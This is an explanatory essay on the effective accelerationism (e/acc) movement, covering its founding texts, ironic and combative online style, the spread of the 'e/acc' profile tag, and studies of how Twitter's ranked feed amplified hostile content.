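# Memes, mood and combative rhetoric in the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement

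## What e/acc is and how its online style can be studied

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that wants people to develop technology, especially artificial intelligence, as fast as possible. It began on Twitter in May 2022 with a few people posting under invented names, and by the end of 2023 some prominent investors and startup founders had added "e/acc" next to their names. Its posting style, a mix of memes, cosmic boasts and insults for people who urged caution about AI, became as well known as its ideas. The neo-Nazi "accelerationists" described in GNET's *From Active Clubs to 'Acceleration Clubs'* (2026) are different people with a different aim.

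### Beliefs and opponents

The founders set out their doctrine in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of rough notes. Beff starts from thermodynamics. He argues that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, that life is one such arrangement, and that intelligence helps life find more energy. He sees companies and states as larger organisms, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that steers resources toward the useful ones (an idea he credits to the philosopher Nick Land, the main source of earlier accelerationism). He then uses Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness within it. From this he concludes that markets full of competing experiments should beat central control, and that heavy regulation slows progress by suppressing variance. His aim is to follow the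 "will of the universe" by hastening a "technocapital singularity", the limit toward which he thinks technology and markets are driving civilization. He does not think intelligence needs to stay human, or even biological.

One reader replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because her body will feed the ecosystem. The story illustrates the obvious objection that how the universe tends to behave doesn't determine what anyone should want.

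Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good, and part of it funds and staffs work on AI risk. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control. Many people in EA and AI safety worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's sympathetic essay on e/acc in the Winter 2024 issue of The New Atlantis, describes AI safety as a small field that the industry long supported without engaging with it much. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 then brought the subject to public attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

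By then e/acc was already ten months old, and its name had been a jab at EA from the start. The founders explained their hostility in a live audio discussion in early 2023, roughly transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Beff recalled that he and a few others "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" in late-night conversations and bonded over it. Their quarrel with EA was about control and morale at least as much as about whether AI is dangerous. Beff's co-founder Bayeslord traced his alarm to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He said, while admitting to "super paraphrasing", that it recommended global surveillance and a world government. He feared that people like Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who funded EA causes, were gaining the power to push politics that way. Beff also talked about gifted friends who had become depressed after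 reading too much about AI doom, and said he wanted to spread "a viral ideology of positivity".

The founders' stated position on safety is milder than the slogans. Asparouhova reports that both repeatedly said they support efforts to align AI with human welfare. Bayeslord once said that "reliability engineering is valuable work" and, in the same statement, that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Quoting only one half of that statement would give readers a different impression of the movement than quoting only the other.

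### Tech Twitter in 2022 and 2023

Tech Twitter is the loose network of founders, engineers, investors and commentators who talk to one another on Twitter, which became X in July 2023. A quote-post shows someone else's post beneath the quoter's own comment, so a user with many followers can show them a stranger's remark to praise or mock. Users can write what they like in their display name, which appears beside every post they make, so "bayeslord (e/acc)" advertised the movement whatever the post was about.

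Live audio rooms on Twitter, called Spaces, were important to e/acc. Bayeslord remembered talking to five or ten people, maybe twenty, at three or four in the morning. According to The New Atlantis, many early participants worked at large technology companies and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble there. A year later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen joined a Space. In another, in March 2023, the musician Grimes warned the founders that they were "freaking people out" and that powerful people were watching.

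In 2016, Twitter also began ranking the home feed by predicted relevance and adding some posts from accounts a user did not follow, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), a study co-written by Twitter staff. By April 2023, Twitter based the ranking on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a post for two minutes.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. They shuffled the two sets and asked the users about every tweet. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47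 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24). Users said they valued the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological one.

They measured hostility toward a political out-group, and nobody has run the same test on the AI debate. It would therefore be premature to conclude that jeers at AI safety researchers spread further than polite objections would have. It's a fair guess, though, that a combative style did not keep posts from spreading.

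### A working vocabulary

A *meme* is an image, phrase or format that people copy and alter. The ending "/acc" is one. Twitter users had left/acc, right/acc and u/acc (for "unconditional") before e/acc appeared, and Grimes later proposed "A / acc", for aligned acceleration. A *shitpost* is a deliberately crude, absurd or provocative post whose seriousness is left unclear. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* includes a clip from January 2023 that the poster called an e/acc shitpost. It contrasts "Nooooo we must reduce our energy consumption or we'll all die" with "WEEEE".

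*Ironic grandiosity* means making cosmic or heroic claims in a joking tone, which readers can take as a joke, a creed or both. One user wrote in July 2022, "Blessed are the e/acc For they will inherit the earth". This style appeals to speakers because it gives them *deniability*, meaning they can later say they were only joking or speaking as a character.

A *pseudonym* is a stable invented name under which a writer can build a reputation, which anonymous writing doesn't allow. The physicist Guillaume Verdon used the pseudonym Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder. Forbes revealed his identity against his will in December 2023.

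*Vibes* are the mood that a text, image or group gives off, as distinct from what it asserts. In the discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, on EA's forum, a critic complained that the movement's vibe doesn't match its argument. The critic said e/acc presents itself as strong, brave and masculine but argues, rather defeatedly, that nobody can win a fight against the universe.

*P(doom)* is a person's subjective estimate of the probability that AI will lead to catastrophe. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *What is up with e/acc* called e/acc the logical viewpoint for someone whose p(doom) is very low.

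In a *pile-on*, many accounts criticise or mock one person at the same time. They may coordinate, but they don't need to. For example, a researcher might post a plea for caution, a popular account might quote it mockingly, and hundreds of strangers might reply within hours.

*Camp framing* presents a debate with many positions as a fight between two sides. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) analyses an example from outside e/acc, the dispute between an "ethics" camp and a "safety" camp. After the pause letter, researchers who study present harms such as bias objected that it dwelt on speculative ones. The tension between the camps was already several years old, but open letters, press coverage and social media posts made it more visible. The disputed questions do not divide neatly between the two camps. They include whether companies profit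 from talk of extinction, whether freely downloadable models are dangerous and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and a person's answer to one does not determine their answers to the others. The paper also draws on conflict research, which finds that sorting people into exclusive groups makes them easier to stereotype and raises the risk of a destructive fight.

Beff described the two camps more starkly: "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death." This division puts both of the quarrelling groups of researchers in the degrowth camp, along with anyone who only wants a safety test.

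### Six questions for every case

A researcher can compare episodes by asking the same six questions about each one. Who spoke, and under what name? What did they say? Was it a joke or a claim? Who was the target? How did the target respond? What effect can anyone document?

It can be hard to tell who is speaking in a post about e/acc and what the post is attacking. In October 2022 a user who went by Daniel posted that "an e/acc guy" at a meetup had told him the point of the movement was to let the robots win, murder us and explore the galaxy without us. Daniel said, in coarse terms, that he found this ideology contemptible. He was criticizing e/acc and repeating what a stranger had told him, so the post shouldn't be quoted as e/acc doctrine.

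It is unclear whether the stranger was joking. Beff's notes, written three months earlier, say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so the anecdote isn't absurd, though nothing in the notes calls for killing anyone. Know Your Meme records no reply from the movement. The documented effect is about two hundred likes, which measure attention but don't show whether anyone was persuaded.

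The hardest question is whether a post is a joke or a claim, partly because vagueness served the founders well. Bayeslord said they were too busy to write long rebuttals, which unintentionally kept their ideas hard to read, and they found that this left critics less to attack. In the LessWrong thread, another commenter described a camp around Beff that shouts "ACCELERATE AT ALL COSTS!" because it makes a better meme than their sincere view. According to the commenter, that view is that campaigns to pause AI resemble the campaigns against nuclear power. If this commenter is right, a post's wording can be a poor guide to its author's views even when the author isn't joking.

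### Limits of the evidence

Some posts are no longer available to study. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) collected nearly five million tweets between March 8 and April 27, 2023, when the pause letter was stirring up the AI debate. By June 15, 18% were no longer publicly visible, usually because the whole account had gone private or disappeared. Newer accounts with few followers lost the most tweets, while replies disappeared less often than average, at 12%. The surviving record of a pile-on from that spring therefore probably overrepresents the well-known participants. Know Your Meme relies on Internet Archive copies even for the movement's earliest tweet and founding newsletter. Talk in the audio rooms is lost unless somebody recorded or transcribed it.

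The material that does survive was selected by people who look for vivid examples. Kevin Roose of the New York Times, in an article that also ran as DT Next's *The Automation Race*, admitted that he first dismissed e/acc as "a fringe novelty" and took notice when people like Andreessen joined its audio rooms. Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher who blogs as worldspiritsockpuppet, suspects in *What is up with e/acc* that the movement "barely exists". She argues that journalists need an opponent of AI safety to interview, and that the typical real one, an engineer who has heard of AI risk but never got round to thinking about it, makes for a dull article.

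Grace is hardly neutral, and she had spoken to about three e/accs. When LessWrong readers discussed her question, one called e/acc "a brief meme, which died" and said its large London meetups had stopped. A supporter replied that they knew plenty of e/acc people on X who don't always use the label, but no one in the thread had a count.

Researchers have mostly measured subjects related to e/acc rather than e/acc itself. *AI discourse analyzed*, an exploratory project posted on the EA Forum, used AI to sort about 740 influential accounts into five groups by the views in their 400,000 tweets. None of the groups is e/acc. The closest, the "Frontier Capability Maximizers", want to scale AI up quickly and treat safety as an engineering problem to solve along the way. The lack of an e/acc group doesn't show that the movement was negligible, because the sample could easily have missed both jokers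 and celebrities. The project grew it from some fifty accounts picked for high-quality discussion and dropped everyone with more than 300,000 followers. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI into 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral ones, but people who are optimistic about that risk don't necessarily support e/acc.

The tag doesn't prove membership either. People were adding it to their profiles for many reasons by September 2023, when The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023) reported its spread. Studio Dirt quotes a Twitter user who called such labels "pronouns for tech people", and Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, sees both EA and e/acc as an easy way to brand oneself as a deep thinker. Andreessen, the movement's most famous recruit, told the founders in early 2023, "I'm not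 sure if I'm a full effective accelerationist, you tell me."

The safest rule is to attribute an attack to e/acc only if its author used the tag or a source documents that person as part of the movement. Contempt for AI safety is not enough, and neither is the word "decel", e/acc's insult for people it accuses of wanting to slow technology, since anyone can use it. The rule misses supporters who never used the tag and includes people who tried it for a week. In a pile-on of four hundred replies, it may leave only a dozen that can fairly be attributed to e/acc.

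## The May 2022 announcement: a joke that introduced a movement

At the end of May 2022 Beff Jezos posted "Introducing effective accelerationism" on Twitter. He wrote that e/acc "is a direct product [of the] tech Twitter schizosphere" and added, "We hope you join us in this new endeavour." Nadia Asparouhova, who quotes the tweet in The New Atlantis, calls it rather grand. It is, but its wording also undercuts the grandeur. "Introducing" is the language of a product launch, and the invitation could come from a letter to donors. The "schizosphere", Twitter slang for accounts that constantly post feverish, half-serious theories, is a less respectable origin than most people launching a philosophy would claim.

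Beff continued the joke on the newsletter platform Substack, where the movement's longer texts appeared. Reletter's directory entry for *Beff's Newsletter* gives the tagline as "Schizoid thoughts about effective accelerationism" and lists a daily schedule and a total of two issues.

### The first texts

It is somewhat unclear who wrote the founding text. Know Your Meme dates the earliest known references to May 31 and June 1, 2022, when three accounts took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". One of them, @zestular, also known as Swarthy, published a newsletter on May 31 that defined the idea at length. Later accounts often credit that newsletter to four people: @zestular, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord and @creatine_cycle. But in the July notes Beff sends readers to "the original post by Swarthy", and by December 2023 he was saying that he and Bayeslord had written "the manifesto",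 by which he may have meant the notes. The four probably worked out the idea together, with Swarthy writing it up first and Beff and Bayeslord writing the version most people later quoted.

According to Asparouhova, Beff and a handful of others had been talking in audio rooms since early in the Covid pandemic. The suddenness implied by "with the boys", which makes it sound as if they founded a philosophy on a night out, was therefore partly an act.

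Swarthy's newsletter addressed "misconceptions" about e/acc when the movement was a day old, so hardly anyone can have had time to form them. The main ones were that e/acc was the same as effective altruism or as right/acc, one of the older "/acc" camps. The name makes both mistakes easy because it takes "effective" from effective altruism and "/acc" from the older camps.

### How the jokes work

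The name "effective altruism" is slightly boastful because it hints that other people's altruism doesn't work. The e/acc founders kept the boastful adjective and replaced "altruism" with "accelerationism." For an effective altruist, "effective" is a promise to check results, such as how many lives a donation saves. In "effective accelerationism," the word shifts attention from whether acceleration is good to how to do it well.

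Beff treated EA's main practice, giving money to charity, the same way. In a post that Mother Jones quotes, he called it "a waste" because a charity isn't a "self-sustaining/growing organism like a corporation", and told people to invest in inspiring startups instead. He was answering EA's own question about where money does the most good, and he chose an answer that would annoy effective altruists. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares e/acc to Waluigi, Nintendo's scheming counterpart to Luigi.

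One reader thought the parody made a real point. In a comment under Mowshowitz's post, a LessWrong user passed on a friend's view that utilitarian effective altruists, who want as much well-being as possible wherever it occurs, more or less have to accept that humanity isn't special. The friend had read the e/acc manifesto as exposing a contradiction between that principle and EA's wish to preserve the human species. That's a generous reading, though the July notes give it some support. Beff calls the insistence on improving humans, rather than moving beyond them, "an awfully anthropocentric view of intelligence". On the other hand, he brings up EA just once in the notes, to contrast himself with its "anti-AGI factions". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.)

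His own name is a simpler joke, a childish swap of Jeff Bezos's initials that makes everything the account posts sound a little silly. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the account, is a fan of Bezos. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, he calls Bezos "one of the great entrepreneurs" and defends billionaires as people who have shown they can allocate capital well. The handle @BasedBeffJezos adds "based", a term of approval for someone who says what he thinks regardless of who objects.

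The physics vocabulary is harder to interpret, because nothing in Beff's July notes marks it as a joke. He writes that "e/acc is about having faith in the dynamical adaptation process", which mixes religious and technical language. Elsewhere in the notes, he writes that "the light of consciousness/intelligence" must be "transduced to non-biological substrates". The "light" sounds religious, but "transduced" is an engineering term for converting a signal from one form to another, and the slash leaves open whether he means consciousness or intelligence. A critic on the EA Forum, in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, was sure that supporters "unironically argue" that the universe has a purpose and that people should serve it.

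Verdon was more playful about this in conversation. He told Fridman that "we talk about thermodynamics being our god". He said supporters sometimes did cult-like things but had no ceremonies or robes, and he agreed when Fridman replied "Not yet".

Earlier in that interview, when Fridman asked about the movement's goals, Verdon said he wanted the "human techno-capital memetic machine" to gain awareness of itself and "hyperstitiously engineer its own growth". (A *hyperstition* is a belief that helps to make itself true.) Fridman asked him to define each of those words. Verdon explained that people work at companies, move money around and pass on ideas, and that he wanted an optimistic movement to help this whole system grow. In those terms, the goal sounds like ordinary pro-business optimism, and it's hard to imagine anyone designing a flag for it, as one Twitter user jokingly did for e/acc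 in June 2022.

Many of the slogans are phrased as commands. In a Substack post called *What the F\* is e/acc?*, which Fridman read aloud, the founders list four goals, each beginning with a verb: increase the energy that humans can harness, increase human flourishing, create AGI, and develop transport to other planets and stars. They describe the energy goal as "climb the Kardashev gradient", after a scale that ranks civilizations by energy use. A civilization at the second level would use the entire output of its sun. The founders write that in the short term, the energy goal "almost certainly means nuclear fission".

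An anonymous poster whom Asparouhova quotes told people to "just build", whether they were working on a spaceship, a family or "better energy policy". The post ends, "Existence will take care of the rest", much as a preacher might say that God will. An order to build is hard to argue with because it isn't true or false, and someone can follow it without holding any view on entropy.

Other slogans are about inevitability. In *E/acc rising*, Michelle Santiago Cortés quotes an e/acc manifesto's claims that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped" and that "going back is not an ...". Neither phrase is in the July notes, so she must be quoting a different text. If nobody can stop the engine, it isn't obvious why anyone needs to be ordered to push it. Verdon would reply that optimism is a hyperstition. He told Fridman that physics makes a better and grander future statistically likely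 "and we can make it so". Daniel Bashir, a machine learning engineer whom Santiago Cortés interviewed, thought inevitability was central to this way of thinking and found it "kind of ahistorical".

### First reactions

Some people liked the announcement, but many didn't understand it. Several posted "What the f*** is e/acc". The title of the founders' Substack is almost identical and may have been a response to these posts.

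The political scientist Samo Burja, who knew the older accelerationism that was fashionable around 2017, wrote that "Accelerationism is unfortunately now just a buzzword" and wondered whether that was unavoidable for Twitter subcultures. Xenogothic, who writes about that older tradition, was much harsher. His post *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), written just after he and two friends had recorded a ninety-minute podcast about e/acc, calls it "rubbish" and a rebranding of neoliberal market optimism for the age of AI.

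Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticizes the tech industry, called the e/acc crowd "absolutely bonkers". "Their fanaticism + god complex is exhausting", she wrote. Burja had complained that the word no longer meant anything, but Gebru objected to how seriously these people took their ideas. Neither was unreasonable, given that the announcement credited the schizosphere and the notes discussed faith. Asparouhova doesn't date any of these posts, so some may respond to the later texts rather than to the tweet.

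### Was there anything behind the joke?

According to Asparouhova, Beff has admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". She quotes only the word "shitpost", so "a bit of" may be her own wording. Either way, the admission doesn't rule out that the announcement was also something more.

The comedy may have covered for a lack of content. Malcolm Collins, a leader of the pronatalist movement, which wants people to have more children, looked for allies in e/acc. He told The Independent that they "don’t seem to have conferences, meetings, foundations, anything like that". He found memes, and blog posts full of technical-sounding jargon. In Citation Needed, Molly White describes both e/acc and EA as a "thin philosophical veneer" over the industry's old impulses. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post accused Beff of deliberately hiding any point he had under "layers of irony and nonsense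 technobabble".

Mike Solana, who runs the tech publication Pirate Wires, defended e/acc in similar terms, writing that it was not even a movement, "just a funny, technologically progressive meme". Mowshowitz called this gaslighting. He replied that memes do not write multiple manifestos or demand that people declare which side they are on. Another commenter thought he was quibbling, since groups of people who share a meme do both.

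The texts better support Mowshowitz's view. The tweet contains no doctrine, but Swarthy had published a definition by the same date, and six weeks later the notes made claims specific enough to dispute. For example, Beff wrote that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, meaning very capable minds without inner experience, because conscious minds would outcompete them. When someone quoted this under Mowshowitz's post, one reader called it a central crux of the dispute, another demanded evidence, and a third argued that Beff was right. The fairer complaint is that nobody could be certain which sentences Beff would defend.

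Many people also seem to have taken up the name without adopting the doctrine. Mowshowitz believes that Beff would accept a future in which AI replaces humanity, though some of Mowshowitz's commenters think this misreads Beff. Citing surveys he doesn't describe, Mowshowitz estimates that "perhaps roughly 15%" of people who use the e/acc label accept such a future. The estimate is rough, but it is a little easier to believe because he opposes the movement and offers the figure in defence of its supporters.

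Those who didn't join for the doctrine may have joined for the mood. Verdon remembers late 2021 and early 2022 as a time when pessimism about technology was spreading, helped by social media algorithms, and says he felt some responsibility to "engineer a movement of viral optimism". In a 2023 audio room he described engineers at big technology companies who had learned to hate themselves for their work, and recalled thinking, "Let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". Joining in a joke about engineers being heroes was much safer than saying it earnestly, which in 2022 could easily have made an engineer seem naive or indifferent to the harm that people blamed on the industry.

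Verdon thinks the jokes also made life harder for critics. He told Fridman that irony camouflaged e/acc early on, letting it grow "under the radar", and that "it's very hard to argue with a cartoon frog" while taking yourself seriously. This is believable, but he was speaking eighteen months later, when the movement had become famous, and remembering a joke as a strategy is flattering. "Inventing a new philosophy with the boys" sounds at least as much like people messing about as like a strategy.

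People could also be optimistic about technology in 2022 without joking. In 2019, the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, had called for "a new science of progress" in The Atlantic under their own names, and a movement had grown up around the idea. So optimism alone can't have been the unfashionable part of e/acc. It was more likely the scale and rudeness of e/acc's version, whose talk of galaxies and machine successors and contempt for worriers would have been embarrassing in an earnest magazine essay.

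In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), published in his newsletter Turing Church, Giulio Prisco considers adopting the label. He recalls discovering extropy, a wildly optimistic philosophy of human empowerment through technology, in the 1990s, and says that e/acc "gives me similar vibes". "Should I call myself an e/acc? Perhaps I will", he writes, and wonders whether his calmer temperament would make him "slow/acc". He says he has looked for reasons not to adopt the name and found none. But he was writing in December 2023, when famous investors had already taken the risk of adopting it, and he had called himself an extropian since the 1990s, so he hardly needed the cover of a joke. Someone explaining in the summer of 2022 why they had joined would be better evidence.

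So the charge that there was nothing behind the joke is mostly wrong. The idea that the joke made optimism easier to express is plausible, but it rests on later recollections. Both views can be partly right, because people who like the mood can easily join in a joke without agreeing to anything, and the joke gives them little reason to read the notes.

Bayeslord used both tones in the statement where he praised "reliability engineering" and wished defeat on "the apocalyptoids". He opened it in the tone of an annoyed headmaster, saying "From now on I don't want to see a single tweet" claiming that e/acc opposed work on AI alignment. The order is funny because e/acc calls itself leaderless, so nobody can give it. The praise that follows is sober, but "reliability engineering" makes alignment sound like routine maintenance, because the phrase describes work people do on bridges and servers.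 "Apocalyptoids" has the same ending as "androids" and "humanoids", which makes worried people sound like a science fiction species. He didn't say who counted as one. Many alignment researchers took up the work because they feared a catastrophe, and they could read the statement as thanking them for their work and hoping they would lose.

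## "e/acc" in profile names: how the style drew people in

During 2023, supporters began adding "e/acc" to their Twitter display names to identify with the movement. This was easy to do and didn't require them to have read Beff's notes on thermodynamics, which many of them probably hadn't.

### Who put it in their names

The best-known people to add the tag were two investors, Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, which gives young startups money and advice. Early in the year Andreessen had told the movement's founders he wasn't sure he was a full effective accelerationist. By December his profile included the tag, as Kevin Roose reported in the column that DT Next republished. Mollman (2023) reported in the Fortune article *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* that Tan had added it too.

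The New Atlantis names three more tech figures who had taken an interest, Chris Prucha (a co-founder of the note-taking app Notion), Ciaran Lee (a co-founder of the customer-service software company Intercom) and Jim O'Neill (a science investor and former US official). Some of the five added the tag, though Asparouhova doesn't say which. She also notes that many of the technologists who took to e/acc didn't work on AI. Tan's main public cause was San Francisco politics, where he organised campaigns to recall officials and supported a group working on homelessness and public safety. Those local issues have little to do with the physics behind e/acc or its vision of intelligence filling the universe, so something else about the movement probably appealed to him.

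The spread of the e/acc tag is hard to date. Machine learning engineer Daniel Bashir told Santiago Cortés in December 2023 that he had started seeing it on more and more profiles a few months earlier, which suggests the summer or early autumn. Counting the tags afterwards is even harder, because Twitter gave researchers only the current version of a profile. *Profile Update* (Choi, Romero and Jurgens, 2023) reconstructed profile changes for an earlier period from a year of Twitter's 10% sample of all activity. Nobody seems to have done the same for e/acc.

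### Why a tag recruited so well

An engineer at a payments company could add "e/acc" to her profile name in a few seconds, without paying a fee, attending a meeting or getting anyone's approval. She could delete it just as quickly if her colleagues laughed. Some effective altruists, by comparison, pledged a tenth of their income to charity.

Suppose a supporter with "e/acc" in her profile name replies to a stranger's post about nuclear power and sees that he has the tag too. If he had put it only in his biography, she would have had to open his profile to find it. Having the tag in their names let supporters recognise one another in any argument, and it made even six of them in a thread seem like a large group.

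Research on other labels gives a rough idea of what might happen next. Choi and colleagues compared 283,793 Twitter users who had added a single identity to their profiles, such as a religion, a job or a political affiliation, with similar users who had changed their profiles in some other way. In the month after the change, tweets in the typical language of the new identity rose by roughly 20 to 40%, and users replied to and retweeted people with the same identity more often. Their topics hardly changed, but their style moved closer to that of people who had displayed the identity all along. If e/acc worked the same way, the engineer would keep posting about payments but start to sound more like Beff. This is only an analogy, because the data end in April 2021, a year before e/acc existed. People who edit their profiles may also already be changing in other ways.

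A newcomer could also hope to be noticed by someone prominent. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once replied to a Beff Jezos post with the joke "you cannot out-accelerate me". In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) give some idea of how much such attention could extend an account's reach. They reanalysed the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023 to see which accounts reached more people in Twitter's ranked feed than in the chronological one. The strongest predictor was whether Elon Musk, the platform's owner, had replied to or retweeted the account in the previous few months. Accounts he had interacted with gained an average of 1.5 extra viewers among the 376 participants in the analysis, a large effect by the usual standards. But Musk may have picked accounts that were already on the rise. His was also by far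 the most prominent account in the data, so a reply from Altman or Andreessen would presumably have done less.

The style had a more practical appeal for founders looking for money, since Andreessen and Tan both decide which startups get funded. Santiago Cortés suspects that many ordinary users hoped to group themselves with such people. Her suspicion is reasonable, though she doesn't quote anyone who admits to it.

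Finally, the tag commits the engineer to very little. Beff calls e/acc a "meta philosophy", and Asparouhova describes it as a shift in sentiment without an agenda, with clearer objections than goals. Some of its leaders were promoting cryptocurrencies and others nuclear fusion. A person could hold almost any view on these subjects and still use the tag to show that they were hopeful about technology and tired of people who weren't. Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compared such labels to putting a university in a profile. He said they let people in tech say "we're doing something really good and that we have a common enemy". The idea of a common enemy meant that the mood wasn't only cheerful.

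One Twitter poll seems to support the idea that people with quite different politics shared this mood. It asked effective accelerationists how they identified politically, and the votes split roughly evenly between left and right. In The New Atlantis, Asparouhova calls the poll informal but "perhaps a meaningful one", because the movement was so close-knit and so online. The poll is still weak evidence, because anyone who saw it could vote, including critics and curious onlookers, and who saw it depended on who had posted and shared it. Asparouhova doesn't give the number of votes or the wording of the options, and people clicking at random would also produce a roughly even split. At most, the poll supports a modest guess that the tag wasn't yet tied to one party in 2023.

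### What supporters said drew them

In a March 2023 audio room, Verdon said that e/acc "was cooked up" when talented engineers at big technology companies felt "crushed by top-down bureaucracy". On the podcast Moment of Zen he described it as a way for "builders to express how they feel about their role in society" and to be happy with their daily lives. This promise is more modest than e/acc's appeals to the will of the universe, and was probably more attractive to people frustrated with office work.

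Accounts of e/acc's appeal often mention relief from gloom. The founders talked about friends whom the surrounding culture had taught to be ashamed of their work. Asparouhova, who is sympathetic, traces this shame to the 2010s, when the public turned against the tech industry and many of its workers came to regret what they had built. She calls e/acc an "antidote" to it. The venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale uses the same word in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, an episode of his podcast, American Optimist. According to the episode notes, dystopian science fiction soured people on technology, and e/acc "resonates with us".

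Supporters also wanted permission to be ambitious. Verdon worked on machine learning at a large company for three years, then quit. To start his own company, he gave up his car, moved in with his parents, borrowed money and spent $100,000 on chips for a houseful of workstations. He tweeted that big tech "selects for pure status-seekers rather than builders". According to Asparouhova, e/acc served as a test of whether someone was a "wagie", internet slang for a person who drifts from one pay cheque to the next. The tag was an odd test, since status-seekers could add it to their profiles as easily as builders could.

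There is less direct testimony about humour. Roose says members bonded over memes, late-night conversations and "shared scorn" for the people they called decels and doomers, so part of the fun was mocking other people. Lonsdale's notes credit viral memes with making e/acc popular, but quickly add that it is also "a cohesive framework".

TodePond's *e/acc towards what?*, an undated page on a personal website, gives a less flattering account of the same appeal. It calls the tag "a gang sign" that men in tech display "to feel young again". But it also says that many young men are just looking for a community, and invites any who are thinking of joining e/acc to write in and join a different one. This is fairly close to what Verdon said about dispirited engineers.

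Nearly all the supporters quoted in these accounts founded the movement or promoted it. They had reason to describe its appeal as noble, though their description may be accurate for the people they knew. Engineers who added the tag for a couple of weeks and then removed it are unlikely to have been interviewed.

### Parties and slogans

On a Monday night in November 2023, hours after OpenAI held a developer event in San Francisco, hundreds of people packed a three-storey nightclub several blocks away for a party called "Keep AI Open". Roose describes a mostly young, mostly male crowd dancing to a DJ set by Grimes beneath screens of anime. He calls the party "a coming-out bash of sorts" for e/acc, which had also begun to hold hackathons, where programmers build something in a day or two.

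A large banner in the nightclub read "Accelerate or Die". In that setting it was obviously a joke, but it also fairly summarized how Beff had seriously described the choice between acceleration and degrowth. Lonsdale later used the slogan, with an exclamation mark, in the title of his podcast episode.

Another sign showed a neural network diagram with the words "Come and Take It". Texan settlers put that motto on a flag in 1835, under a picture of a cannon that Mexican soldiers had come to collect, and American gun owners still use the motto. The comparison between AI and guns persisted, at least around Verdon. The headline of Reason's interview *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) includes the question of whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI".

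A party showed people who had only seen the tag online that the others using it were real. The turnout doesn't show how many there were, because a free-spirited party in San Francisco with a famous musician playing, on the night of a big AI event, would have drawn a crowd for almost any host.

### Copies of the tag

Supporters also made their own versions of the tag, and by December 2023 Santiago Cortés had counted at least seven. Programmers call a modified copy of a project a *fork*, and three months earlier a user had posted the joke "are you Beff Jezos? name 10 e/acc forks". The user was imitating music snobs who demand that a stranger in a band T-shirt name ten of the band's songs. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc, which favoured defensive technologies.

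Some people who worried about AI adopted a similar habit and put their p(doom) in their profiles. In a display name, the number serves much the same purpose as a slogan, though it looks more careful. A stranger can tell at a glance roughly where the person stands and decide whether to be friendly. The number leaves out the reasoning behind it, just as "e/acc" leaves out Beff's physics. Nobody appears to have counted these profiles either, so we know the habit spread to the other side but not how common it became.

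Bashir accepted that labels might help to sort views that cluster together, but thought people could "just have opinions on things" without calling themselves, say, effective pragmatists.

### Did the feed favour bombast?

When Forbes identified Verdon as the man behind Beff Jezos, he told the magazine that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the persona's intensity was "what gets algorithmically amplified". Reason quotes an example, in which Beff tells people building AI, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." Was he right that Twitter spread this kind of language further?

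None of the researchers who have looked at hostile content on the platform studied e/acc. They mostly studied American party politics, so their results apply to Beff only by analogy.

An early and much-cited study made it look very plausible that attacking opponents helps posts spread. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word about the opposing political side was associated with about 67% higher odds of a post being shared. On Facebook, such words predicted laughing reactions as well as angry ones, which suggests that readers enjoyed the mockery. But the sharing result is a correlation about what people chose to share, so it can't show how a ranking system would have treated the posts.

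Milli and colleagues came closer to testing Verdon's claim by comparing the ranked and chronological feeds of the same people at the same moment. Their audit, whose journal version appeared in 2025, found more anger and hostility in the ranked feed. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was larger, at 0.75 standard deviations. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets, and very slightly better about their own.

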